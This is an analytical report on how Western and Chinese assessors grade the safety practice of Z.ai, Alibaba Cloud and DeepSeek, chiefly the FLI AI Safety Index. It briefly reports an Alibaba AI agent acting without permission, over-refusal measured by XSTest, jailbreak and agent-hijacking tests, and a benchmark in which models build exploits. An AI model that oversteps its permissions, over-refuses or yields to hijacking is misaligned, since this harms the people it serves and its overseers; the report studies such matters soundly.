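# How Western and Chinese evaluations assess the safety practice of Chinese AI developers

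## Who assesses Chinese AI developers, and what a grade can measure

Several Western and Chinese organisations assess how advanced AI developers guard against the harm their systems could do, either by grading the companies or by testing their models. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts gave nine companies letter grades in six domains. No company got more than a C+ overall, and the three Chinese companies were graded much lower, with a D- for Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud and an F for DeepSeek.

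The evidence that FLI sent to those experts includes results that are hard to reconcile with the grades. On HELM Safety, a Stanford suite of five tests that mostly check whether a model refuses harmful requests, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-max-preview averaged 0.98 out of 1, slightly ahead of the best American models. On AIR-Bench, another Stanford suite, with 5,694 tests based on regulations and company policies, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 came first with 0.94. In Current Harms, the domain that includes such tests, the reviewers gave both companies a C- and Meta a D-, although Meta finished above them overall. Meta's grade is hard to compare with theirs because its model, Muse Spark, had no score on any of the domain's four test suites. The D- must therefore rest on other evidence, and one reviewer mentioned the company's record on children's safety.

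A company can therefore place near the bottom of a safety ranking even if its model gets a top score on a safety test, because the ranking counts much besides how models behave. Nobody can interpret a D- without knowing what the grade counts and who decided what it should count.

### The companies

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, in Beijing in 2019. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, with revenue of $105 million in 2025. By mid-July its market value had risen from $7 billion to about $65 billion. These figures come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters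 outside the developer's control.

Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the e-commerce group Alibaba, makes the Qwen models. It releases the weights of its less powerful models but not those of its top "Max" models. DeepSeek releases the weights of its best models. It became famous with its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was meeting Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) recount in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

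FLI chose companies based on a leaderboard of model capability on 11 April 2026, their continued investment, and its wish to include North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its investment in advanced research. FLI graded only three Chinese developers, too few to judge the Chinese industry as a whole. Moonshot AI, MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent are all missing. Moonshot is the most notable omission, since CAISI called its Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. CAISI also found that the later Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of hacking ability, compared with about 21% for GLM-5.2.

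### The assessors and their interests

FLI's stake in the assessment comes from its advocacy. The institute, which Max Tegmark chairs, has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Several of its reviewers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, share the concern, and the criteria partly reflect it. Of the 37 indicators in the FLI Index, one records whether a company answered FLI's own survey, and another whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Readers who find these fears overblown may want to discount the grades, but the bias is not obviously national. The three F grades went to an American company (xAI), a Chinese one (DeepSeek) and a European one (Mistral),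 and the panel includes Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

A Stanford-led group of academics runs a narrower assessment. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, including Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, but not Z.ai. The group says it wants to get companies to disclose more. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores.

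SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates the documents in which companies set out how they will manage severe risks. It uses 65 criteria, as Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI also shares its evidence with FLI and supplies the indicators for FLI's Safety Frameworks domain, although FLI's reviewers do their own scoring. Low marks from both are therefore only partly independent of each other.

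CAISI, the American government centre, is the most open about its national allegiance. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, and it succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. NIST's page under the centre's current name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists a mandate that includes evaluating "adversary" systems, looking for backdoors in them and securing American dominance of international standards. When it announced its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI warned of risks to US national security from their security flaws and censorship. Still, it publishes its methods in some detail and reports results favourable to a Chinese developer. In one comparison, GLM-5.2 seemed to resist hijacking attempts better than the other open-weight models.

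Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, reports on AI safety in China and tests models. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, said in an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that it takes part in national standards committees, advises government bodies and helps leading AI companies write safety policies. It may therefore be testing the models of companies it advises, and it has reason to stay on good terms with the authorities. However, Concordia AI said in its 2023 newsletter *AI Safety in China #1* that it had no government affiliation and took no money from any government or political group.

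Two other Chinese testers have closer ties to the government. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry, which is also responsible for growing the sector. Shanghai AI Lab is a government-backed research institute. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a working group on AI safety standards, and CAICT's Wei Kai is a vice-chair, so both testers also help write the standards. Their tests range from checking for output that China considers harmful to its national image to checking whether a model could advise on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work "sometimes unclear".

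*Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report from an international scientific exchange on AI safety, lists Tegmark, Russell and another FLI reviewer, Tegan Maharaj, on its steering committee alongside Tse and Zhou. Many of these people know each other and at least some share the same concerns, so they are not two separate camps.

### Practice, disclosure and model behaviour

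A grade can describe what a company does, what it publishes, or how its models behave, and these can easily differ. Z.ai has published no policy on severe risks. Yet *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August 2026 the company withheld the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it. FLI could not take this into account because it had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. A published commitment may also not last. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published pledges to pause development if their models came near certain danger points, and FLI found that all four have since weakened or voided them.

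Z.ai lacks a safety framework, which is a published document in which a company names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and commits to what it will do if a model has them. FLI's reviewers look at how the company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds, which safeguards follow when a model crosses one, and who has the authority to stop a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes its criteria from nuclear power, aviation and finance, and supports each score with a quotation from the company's document, so its scores are easy to check. This method can't be applied to Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, because none of them has published a framework.

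Frameworks depend on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with severe harm, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or act outside human control. Testers first have to get the model to perform at its best, often by using a version without the usual refusals and giving it tools. ExploitBench, the hacking test on which Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can, and the testers count how many of 16 markers of progress it reaches. A safety grade depends on how the company responded to the danger that a high score indicates.

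HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, the Stanford benchmarks on which the Chinese models scored highly, chiefly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Refusing a blunt request is weak evidence that a model will refuse a subtler one. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks. The high Stanford scores are therefore good evidence about everyday misuse but rather poor evidence about frontier risk, meaning severe risk from the most capable general-purpose models.

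A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs and close abusers' accounts. Once the weights are public, anyone who downloads them can leave out the filters and train away the refusals. CAISI ran the downloaded weights of GLM-5.2 on its own machines and tested the American models with their makers' extra filters switched on. This comparison is fair for judging what a criminal could do with the downloaded weights, but it describes less well what a customer of Z.ai's own service would encounter.

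| Assessor | What it works from | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | Public documents, a company survey, press reports, other people's benchmarks | A mixture: practice as far as disclosure shows it, disclosure itself, some model behaviour |
| Stanford's transparency index | Company reports, or public information that the team gathers itself | Disclosure |
| SaferAI | Published safety frameworks | Disclosure, and the quality of what a company promises |
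| CAISI | Its own tests | Model behaviour and capability |
| Concordia AI | Its own tests of models from Chinese and Western developers | Model behaviour and capability |
| CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab | Their own tests | Model behaviour and capability |

None of the seven observes practice directly. FLI comes closest to trying, but it admits that poor transparency is difficult to tell from poor practice because companies control what they disclose.

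### Three explanations of a low grade, and their signs

A low grade may reflect weak practice (the company does too little), missing evidence (the company does more than the assessors can see), or mismatched norms (the criteria reward customs that the company's home system does not use). The most conspicuous fact about the three Chinese companies is that they have no published safety framework. All three explanations predict this, so choosing between them requires observations on which their predictions differ.

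If a company's safety practice is weak, looking harder should turn up no further evidence of safety work. A company that publishes nothing about safety in English should publish nothing in Chinese either, and should have little to report when assessors question it directly. Its models should do badly when outsiders test for dangers it never mentions, and its promises should lapse without consequence. Rivals under the same laws might visibly do more, which would show that more was possible. ByteDance's new safety department, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026, is an example of the kind of evidence to look for. Silence alone does not establish that practice is weak. *The problem with DeepSeek*, from the newsletter Transformer, observed that DeepSeek does not appear to have tested its V3.2 model for safety before release. That may well be right, but the observation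 describes only the public record.

If grades are low mainly because assessors lack evidence, tests and policies should turn up in Chinese-language papers, filings or product documents, and a company's grade should rise when it talks to its assessors, even if its conduct stays the same. Something like this does happen with disclosure scores. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own reports did considerably better, and the team had to compile the evidence on Alibaba and DeepSeek itself. FLI's survey provides another small test. Z.ai completed it, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not, yet Z.ai scored 0.88 overall on a scale that runs to 4.3 and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87. One pair of companies cannot settle much, since Z.ai might have scored even lower without its answers, but the gap would probably be larger if silence were the main reason for the low grades.

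If mismatched norms affect the grade, Chinese companies should lose points mainly where they follow a law or state standard and Western companies make voluntary pledges. An assessor who starts from Chinese rules should rate the same conduct higher. FLI allows for this by giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation and acknowledging that the scarcity of voluntary commitments in China may partly reflect what regulators there expect.

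"Mismatch" can mean two things, however. A Chinese rule may address the same danger by another route. For example, Chinese law requires companies to label AI-generated content, which firms elsewhere do by choice, so marking a Chinese company down for having no voluntary policy would be unfair. Or the rule may address a different danger. The China Media Project argues that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT has ranked loss of control over AI as a medium-to-low governance priority because it considers this unlikely soon. A low grade on frontier risk would then be accurate, whether or not those priorities are right.

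The European company Mistral came last in the FLI Index, and the American company xAI also failed, so Chinese customs cannot be the only cause of low grades. Mistral told Axios that the index's approach penalises open-source efforts. If it does, DeepSeek and Z.ai are losing points for releasing their models openly, which a company in any country could choose to do.

The explanation for a low grade may differ from one indicator to the next, even within the same domain. DeepSeek could get a single F because it skipped tests for help with biological weapons, has an internal complaints channel that no outsider has seen, and lost a further point for not signing a European code. The possible explanations therefore have to be compared separately for each indicator.

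## Reading the grades in the Western indices

FLI's reviewers grade whole domains rather than single indicators, so anyone who wants to know why Z.ai got a D- has to infer the reasons from six domain grades, a few quoted comments and the evidence available to the reviewers. This works reasonably well for some domains and badly for others.

### How FLI arrives at a grade

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June. Its staff read company documents, research papers and news reports, took results from public benchmarks, and e-mailed every company a 35-question survey. They arranged the evidence by company and indicator in tables called grading sheets, which they sent to seven reviewers. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in each domain that matched their expertise. FLI converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3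 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them for each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

Every domain therefore counts for one sixth of the overall score, regardless of how many indicators it has. Safety Frameworks has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten, so a typical safety-framework indicator weighs about two and a half times as much as a typical information-sharing one. A company that gains a full grade point in one domain raises its overall score by about 0.17 points.

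FLI lets each reviewer decide how to weight the indicators within a domain and keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside the panel can tell how much any indicator counted. Two reviewers could weight the same evidence in opposite ways, and reviewers do seem to use this freedom. In the July 2025 edition, FLI quoted one who had put more weight on how companies treat and govern risks than on how well they understand them, reasoning that understanding achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it.

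The panel is also small enough for one reviewer's grade to matter. If four reviewers grade a domain and one of them gives an F instead of a C, the domain score drops by 0.5 and the overall score by 0.08. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, which is too little for their order to be meaningful.

The letter grades are less precise than the scores. The Future of Life Institute appears to give each score the highest letter whose value it reaches, without rounding up, judging from the scores and letters it prints side by side. OpenAI's 2.28 is therefore a C, because a C+ starts at 2.3. It is listed as a C+ in the text of the full report, but as a C in the report's results table and in the two-page summary. A D starts at 1.0 and a D- at 0.7, so xAI missed a D- by 0.05, and an F can mean any score from zero to just under 0.7.

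### The July 2026 results by domain

| Domain (number of indicators) | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment (6) | F | F | F | D+ | D- | F |
| Current Harms (9) | C- | C- | D- | D- | F | F |
| Safety Frameworks (4) | D- | D- | F | C- | D | F |
| Existential Safety (4) | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance & Accountability (4) | F | D- | F | D+ | F | F |
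| Information Sharing (10) | D | D | D- | D+ | D | D- |
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) | F (0.33) |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud get their best grades in Current Harms, the only domain based largely on how models behave. Both get a C-, one step below the C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. DeepSeek gets a D-, tied for its best grade in any domain. All three Chinese developers get an F in Risk Assessment, where reviewers look for published accounts of dangerous capability evaluations, and in Existential Safety, where they look for published plans and research on controlling very advanced systems.

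The contrast between models and documents is real but imperfect. Information Sharing, which covers only what companies disclose and sign, is the second-best domain for both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Six of the nine companies failed Existential Safety and the highest grade was a D+, so an F there barely distinguishes a company from its rivals.

A company can also get an F in a domain where reviewers gave it some credit. Z.ai's overall score of 0.88 implies a total of about 5.3 points over six domains. Even at the top of each letter's range, its C-, D- and D would add up to only about 4.3. The remaining point must come from the three domains it failed, so at least some reviewers gave it credit there.

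The Current Harms domain contains four benchmark suites, including the two from Stanford on which the Chinese models did well. On the third, TrustLLM, which covers areas including truthfulness, fairness and privacy, Alibaba's model came second of eight with 0.60, behind Anthropic's at 0.62. The fourth is a set of six tests from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, on which lower scores are better. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 averaged 54.5 and Alibaba's model 56.3, both slightly better than Google's 57.7. Alibaba's model has no score for one of the six tests, which measures whether attackers can get AI agents to break their rules. Most other models did badly on that test, so Alibaba's average would probably be worse if it were included.

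According to FLI, DeepSeek and Mistral performed much worse on the benchmarks than the other companies. Mistral did come last on all four suites, but the scores hardly support the claim about DeepSeek. Its V4 Pro matched Google's model on TrustLLM (0.57), scored slightly higher on AIR-Bench (0.78 to 0.77) and was moderately behind on the other two. Yet Google DeepMind got a C and DeepSeek a D-, a difference of at least a full grade point, most of which must be due to something other than benchmark scores.

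One of the domain's indicators records that DeepSeek releases the weights of its best model with nothing to stop users from removing the safeguards. This may have lowered its grade, but Z.ai does the same and got a C-. The two companies differ most clearly on AIR-Bench, where Z.ai's GLM 5.1 ranked first. Reviewers may have given that result a lot of weight, but the grades are confidential, so this can't be checked.

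Two further indicators in this domain cover safety incidents and military use. Reviewers criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind over lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides, and Meta over a $375 million jury finding on children's safety. The only incident they mentioned for Alibaba Cloud involved an AI agent that acted without permission, which they thought the company had handled properly. Such evidence comes largely from courts and investigative journalists. If Chinese courts and newspapers reveal fewer such cases, or reveal them only in Chinese, missing evidence raises the Chinese companies' grades in Current Harms instead of lowering them.

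The three comparison companies help to show what the Chinese grades respond to:

- xAI is close to the reverse of Z.ai. It has a safety framework and publishes some evaluations, which bring it a D and a D- where Z.ai gets a D- and an F. It fails Current Harms, where reviewers criticised it over the mass generation of sexual images, including of minors.
- Mistral has the same letter as DeepSeek in every domain except Current Harms. Like DeepSeek, it releases the weights of its best model, has no safety framework and did not answer the survey. A European company with DeepSeek's disclosure habits thus gets much the same grades.
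- Meta leads Z.ai by 0.44 overall despite a lower grade in Current Harms. Its advantage lies in the four domains where it has published or supplied documents, among them a long report on the dangerous capabilities of its Muse Spark model.

Meta's case also suggests how quickly publication can change a grade. In December 2025 Meta scored 1.10, slightly behind Z.ai's 1.12. It then published a fuller framework and more detailed evaluations, answered the survey for the first time, and rose to 1.32. Some of that gain surely reflects new work, but the grades don't separate this from existing work that Meta disclosed for the first time.

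### Three editions and what changed between them

The Chinese companies' grades rose sharply in late 2025 and then fell back. FLI changed a good deal about the index over the same period, so these swings may not reflect changes in the companies' conduct.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
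| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Companies graded | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Material on Chinese law | short notes | structured summary for each domain | structured summary, updated |
| DeepSeek model | R1 | R1 | V4 |

DeepSeek is the most instructive case because its score almost tripled between the two 2025 editions, even though the Future of Life Institute assessed the same model, R1, in both. The increase came from four domains: Information Sharing (0 to 1.74), Risk Assessment (0 to 1.00), Current Harms (0.85 to 1.67) and Safety Frameworks (0 to 0.55). Governance fell slightly and Existential Safety stayed at zero.

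FLI had replaced some of the tests in Current Harms. The July 2025 edition included a contest, run with the UK's AI Security Institute, in which attackers tried to subvert AI agents, and a test by the technology company Cisco of how easily a model's safeguards can be broken. Reviewers singled out DeepSeek for its very high failure rates in this kind of testing, and FLI advised it to fix its "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" before its next release. FLI then dropped both tests because they could not be repeated on newer models, and brought in tests from the Center for AI Safety. This removed DeepSeek's worst results from the evidence, whether or not it had fixed the problem. The reviewers also praised Chinese companies for labelling AI-generated content, as a national standard requires. The new tests and the praise for labelling could each have raised the score, and together they probably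 explain most of the increase.

The jump in Information Sharing is harder to trace. FLI added three indicators on voluntary commitments to this domain and moved in a fourth, on lobbying and public policy, from the governance domain. The new indicators on commitments probably did not help DeepSeek much, since FLI was still urging it to sign the European Union's code of practice in the same edition. The reviewers' comments suggest that the jump had more to do with DeepSeek's contributions to national safety standards and the duty to report incidents under Chinese law. DeepSeek's employees had also begun to speak more openly about frontier risk, a modest change in conduct. But the legal duty applies to every company in China, and reviewers learned more about it from the new briefing on Chinese regulation that FLI had added to the grading sheets.

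The panel had also changed, with Yi Zeng and the computer scientist Sharon Li joining for the December edition. Zeng, who works in Beijing, presumably knew more about Chinese practice than most of the other panelists. It is not known whether he graded the Chinese companies more generously.

Z.ai's rise from 0.62 to 1.12 looks more like a reward for disclosure. Its largest gain was in Risk Assessment, from 0.35 to 1.50. FLI reported that Z.ai had told it more about its testing, and reviewers praised it as the only company that let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. This is the index's clearest example of missing evidence lowering a score, since Z.ai's score rose when it explained more of what it did. By July 2026, however, Z.ai had an F in Risk Assessment, and FLI counted it among the companies with little of substance to assess in that domain.

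Part of the fall in 2026 was shared across companies. Of the eight companies in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, six got a lower letter in Risk Assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI both went from a B to a C+, although they were still publishing detailed evaluations. FLI says its reviewers grade against absolute standards and not against other companies, so a company's grade should not fall just because others improved. Reviewers may have become stricter, or may have expected more testing of more capable models. The panel had also changed, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman leaving and Robert Trager, a specialist in international governance, joining. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each scored exactly 1.00 in this domain in December, so modestly stricter grading would have been enough to give them an F. Z.ai's score fell by at least 0.8, which is more than OpenAI's could have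 fallen and harder to explain by stricter grading alone.

The other declines were mainly in Governance and Information Sharing, where all three Chinese companies scored lower than before. FLI says that its assessment of the weaker companies' governance "turned largely on absence of evidence". Some reviewers found nothing to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others counted it in their favour that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower. A grade can therefore change because reviewers treat missing evidence differently, even if nothing has changed at the company.

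In Current Harms, by contrast, Z.ai rose from a D to a C- and Alibaba Cloud from a D+ to a C-, and there is evidence that the models changed. In December 2025, FLI advised Z.ai to improve its results on tests of operational and content risks. By May 2026, GLM 5.1 had the best score of the eight tested models in both categories on AIR-Bench. However, it also had by far the lowest score, 0.46, on XSTest, which checks whether a model can be harmless without becoming unhelpful. Refusing too readily would explain both results, since AIR-Bench rewards refusals, but it would not explain why GLM 5.1 also came last on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful requests that such a model should refuse. Z.ai's models have probably become safer in some respects, but these results do not make clear how.

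DeepSeek's Current Harms grade instead fell from a D+ to a D-, but the model and two of the indicators were new. Readers can't separate the effects of these two changes using the published letter grades.

### What FLI cannot tell from its evidence

In all three editions, FLI admits that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. It tried to work around the problem by choosing indicators on which it could see meaningful differences between companies. For instance, it leaves out how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this. But an indicator may show differences because some companies publish the relevant information and others do not.

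FLI also says that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. A company gets credit for a thorough test only if it describes the test, so the safety practices of a company that doesn't disclose its tests could be worse than, better than or the same as those of one that does. This affects every company that stays silent, including Mistral, but it puts all three Chinese companies at a disadvantage to some degree.

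Language may add to the problem. In July 2025, FLI warned that language barriers might have affected its assessment of non-English sources, and called its methodology "rather Western-centric". It has since added summaries of Chinese law, but these don't cover what individual companies have published in Chinese.

The survey is FLI's main way of filling gaps in the evidence, and its effect on scores seems to vary. Anthropic scored 2.64 in July 2025, when it did not answer, and 2.67 in December, when it did. Google DeepMind also answered for the first time in December and gained 0.32, but OpenAI gained 0.21 after answering both times. Anthropic probably gained so little from answering because it had already published so much. DeepSeek has published hardly anything, so it would gain more by answering, provided its answers were good.

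Z.ai has answered the survey for all three editions. Sixteen of the survey's questions cover whistleblowing, the subject of three of the four governance indicators. Z.ai still got an F in Governance in July 2026, and FLI found no clear governance structure or channel for whistleblowers. Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer, got a D-. In this domain at least, Z.ai's grade more plausibly reflects weak practice than missing evidence.

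The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) recommendations differ less between companies than its grades do. On its results page, FLI gives Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek three identically worded recommendations: publish a full safety framework, move from passively deferring to regulation to doing their own safety research, and set up a whistleblower policy. It also states that each company lacks a clear whistleblowing channel. In December 2025, however, FLI had noted that Alibaba's code of ethics describes established channels for employees to report concerns. These channels may offer little protection in practice, and reviewers mentioned a case of retaliation against an Alibaba employee who had reported a sexual assault. Even so, the evidence about each company is a better guide to its practice than the standard recommendations.

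According to the same paragraph, each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". In context, this probably means that much of the little credit these companies received was for things the law requires them to do, although it could be misread to mean that Chinese rules lowered the grades.

### Stanford's index, AI Lab Watch and SaferAI

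Three other Western schemes are often mentioned alongside the FLI Index. The Index draws on two of them, and none resolves the questions the FLI grades leave open.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the Stanford-led project of Wan and colleagues, is the Western index most independent of FLI. It has covered Alibaba and DeepSeek in only one edition and Z.ai in none, so it cannot show a trend for any of the three. It also covers matters such as training data that have little to do with frontier risk. Because it measures how much companies disclose, a low score cannot show whether a company's safety practice is weak or just undisclosed. The index is useful mainly as a check on FLI's grades for Information Sharing.

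AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, tracks what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks. According to FLI, he last updated it on 15 September 2025, so anything it records about Chinese developers predates GLM-5, DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's current models. FLI uses AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research for one of the four indicators in Existential Safety, then adds later papers and papers from companies the list does not cover. For those companies, the count of papers depends on how well FLI's staff search, and a paper that appeared only in Chinese would be easy to miss.

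SaferAI's ratings are more current, updated in July 2026, but its method has no text to score for the three Chinese companies and Mistral. An assessor can leave such companies out or give them zero, but a zero looks like a measurement of quality. It would give a company that tests carefully in private the same score as one that does not test at all.

FLI's Safety Frameworks domain, which uses SaferAI's indicators, shows how arbitrary such a number can be. In July 2025 Zhipu AI and DeepSeek both got 0 because, FLI explained, neither had published a comparable framework. Zhipu AI had promised one at the international AI summit in Seoul the year before. In December 2025 neither company had a framework yet, but Z.ai got 0.88 and DeepSeek 0.55. Reviewers had started to give credit for other things, such as Z.ai's investment in its safety team and its commitment that, if testing finds a model's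 risk unacceptable, it will show regulators the instructions that steer the model. In July 2026 Alibaba Cloud moved from an F to a D-, also without a framework. FLI says reviewers raised its grade and Z.ai's a little because both have dedicated safety teams.

These small credits make the domain fairer to companies that do some safety work without writing a policy, but they also make it less clear what the domain measures. Z.ai received a D- without a framework, only one step below the D that xAI received with one. Reviewers described xAI's thresholds as "effectively non-binding" because nobody at the company has a defined duty to act when a model crosses them. If the reviewers are right, xAI's framework gives outsiders little more assurance than they have about Z.ai.

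A scheme based on published frameworks can establish less about Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek than a grade suggests, but its findings still matter. None of the three has told the public which dangerous capabilities would lead it to delay a release, or who could order the delay. Customers and foreign governments therefore have no stated policy to hold the companies to if something goes wrong. The grades do not show whether the companies' engineers test for those capabilities anyway.

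## Finding what each company has disclosed, in Chinese and in English

A company can describe a safety test in a technical paper, a listing document or a talk in Chinese without writing a safety policy, and an assessor who looks only for policies will miss the test. An assessor has to search all of these places before deciding whether Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek does little about severe risks or does a good deal that foreigners have not read. The evidence the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent its reviewers on 3 June 2026 is a good place to start because its gaps are specific.

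### What FLI recorded in June 2026

FLI looked for published dangerous capability evaluations in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming (a model hiding aims its developer did not intend), and manipulation of people. It entered "Not Mentioned" in all five for DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, as it did for the European company Mistral.

The phrase refers to a company's documents. It can't mean that the company does no testing, because FLI also used it for OpenAI and Meta in the manipulation category, and both publish long reports on other dangers. FLI's table links to a source document for Z.ai's GLM-5 and for the five models from American-owned companies, but not for DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral's model. For those three, readers can't tell whether FLI's staff searched a technical report and found nothing, or found no report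 to search.

GLM-5 has two partial entries. Under biological risk, FLI noted that Z.ai had released the same version of the model that went through its final safety evaluations, but found no details of those evaluations. This is weak evidence that Z.ai tested for biological risk. FLI's note matches Z.ai's reply to a survey question worded as if a final round of evaluations had happened.

On cyber risk, FLI counted Anthropic's results on the CyberGym benchmark but not Z.ai's. The benchmark has 1,507 tasks in which a model has to reproduce vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Z.ai's technical report for GLM-5 gave the model's score of 43.2% as a benchmark result, and FLI told its reviewers that the score was "not related to risk assessment". Anthropic reports CyberGym as one of several tests behind a judgement about how dangerous its model is.

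That distinction is reasonable, since a score does little for safety until someone at the company decides what follows from it. But FLI did not apply the distinction strictly. Its entry for xAI's Grok 4.1 lists two public cyber benchmarks and a comparison with other models, but no risk level. xAI did present the results as evidence about misuse, and it got a D- in Risk Assessment, while Z.ai got an F. The passages FLI cites take up about three pages of xAI's model card, so a company that has already run any such tests can earn some credit by writing a few pages about them.

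FLI also found no explanation from the three Chinese companies of how they get a model to perform at its best in dangerous capability tests, no outside testing before release, and no public scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws in a model's behaviour. On the domain's last two indicators, none of the nine companies had an outside body review its safety evaluations or had run a controlled trial of whether its current model helps people to cause harm. The Chinese companies therefore fall behind on four indicators, and one detailed model report could address three of them.

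### Where to search, and what each source can prove

An assessor first needs to list the names that a company uses. Searching only for "Z.ai", for example, will miss a lot. The company was formerly Zhipu AI, and its shares trade under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*. The US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist as Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology. Its chatbot is called Qingyan or ChatGLM. It also offered one of its models to the public anonymously, as "Ox Alpha", before confirming that this was GLM-5.3 Flash, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

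| Source | What it can prove | How assessors miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports and model cards | Which tests the company says it ran, and the results | The test appears among capability scores, or in a paper about training methods |
| Company policies | What the company has promised users or staff | The Chinese and English versions differ, or the parent company publishes the policy |
| Prospectuses and annual reports | Who runs the company, and which risks it tells investors about | The company files under its legal name, and few AI researchers read such documents |
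| Regulatory filings | That the company went through a required procedure | The test results usually stay with the regulator |
| Chinese-language statements and conference talks | What named employees say about risk | Nobody translates the recording or the social media post |
| Survey answers | Practices that the company has not published | The company does not reply, or the assessor cannot verify the reply |

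Model reports deserve the most weight because other researchers can criticise the method and sometimes repeat the test. A conference talk deserves much less because a senior employee can take loss of control seriously without the company testing for it. A talk that shows this concern would still count under FLI's indicator on whether leaders acknowledge extreme risks.

Regulatory filings are useful mainly for judging how much Chinese law requires, and any reports that companies submit under voluntary industry commitments mainly help in judging whether they keep those commitments.

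FLI also surveyed the companies, e-mailing its questions on 20 April 2026, about six weeks before it stopped collecting evidence. Z.ai replied, as did Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Survey answers can reveal practices that appear in no document, but FLI has to take them on trust.

Each disclosure also needs a publication date, to distinguish a company that started disclosing after FLI's cut-off from one that was misjudged because its March report went unread.

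### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's most substantial safety document is in the supplementary material to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which *Nature* published in September 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues tested the R1 model on public safety benchmarks, on DeepSeek's own test questions, in several languages and against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). They rate R1's safety as moderate, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when DeepSeek adds a separate system that screens risky conversations. They also concede that a jailbroken R1 might produce plans for making explosives, and that anyone who retrains the open model could weaken its protections.

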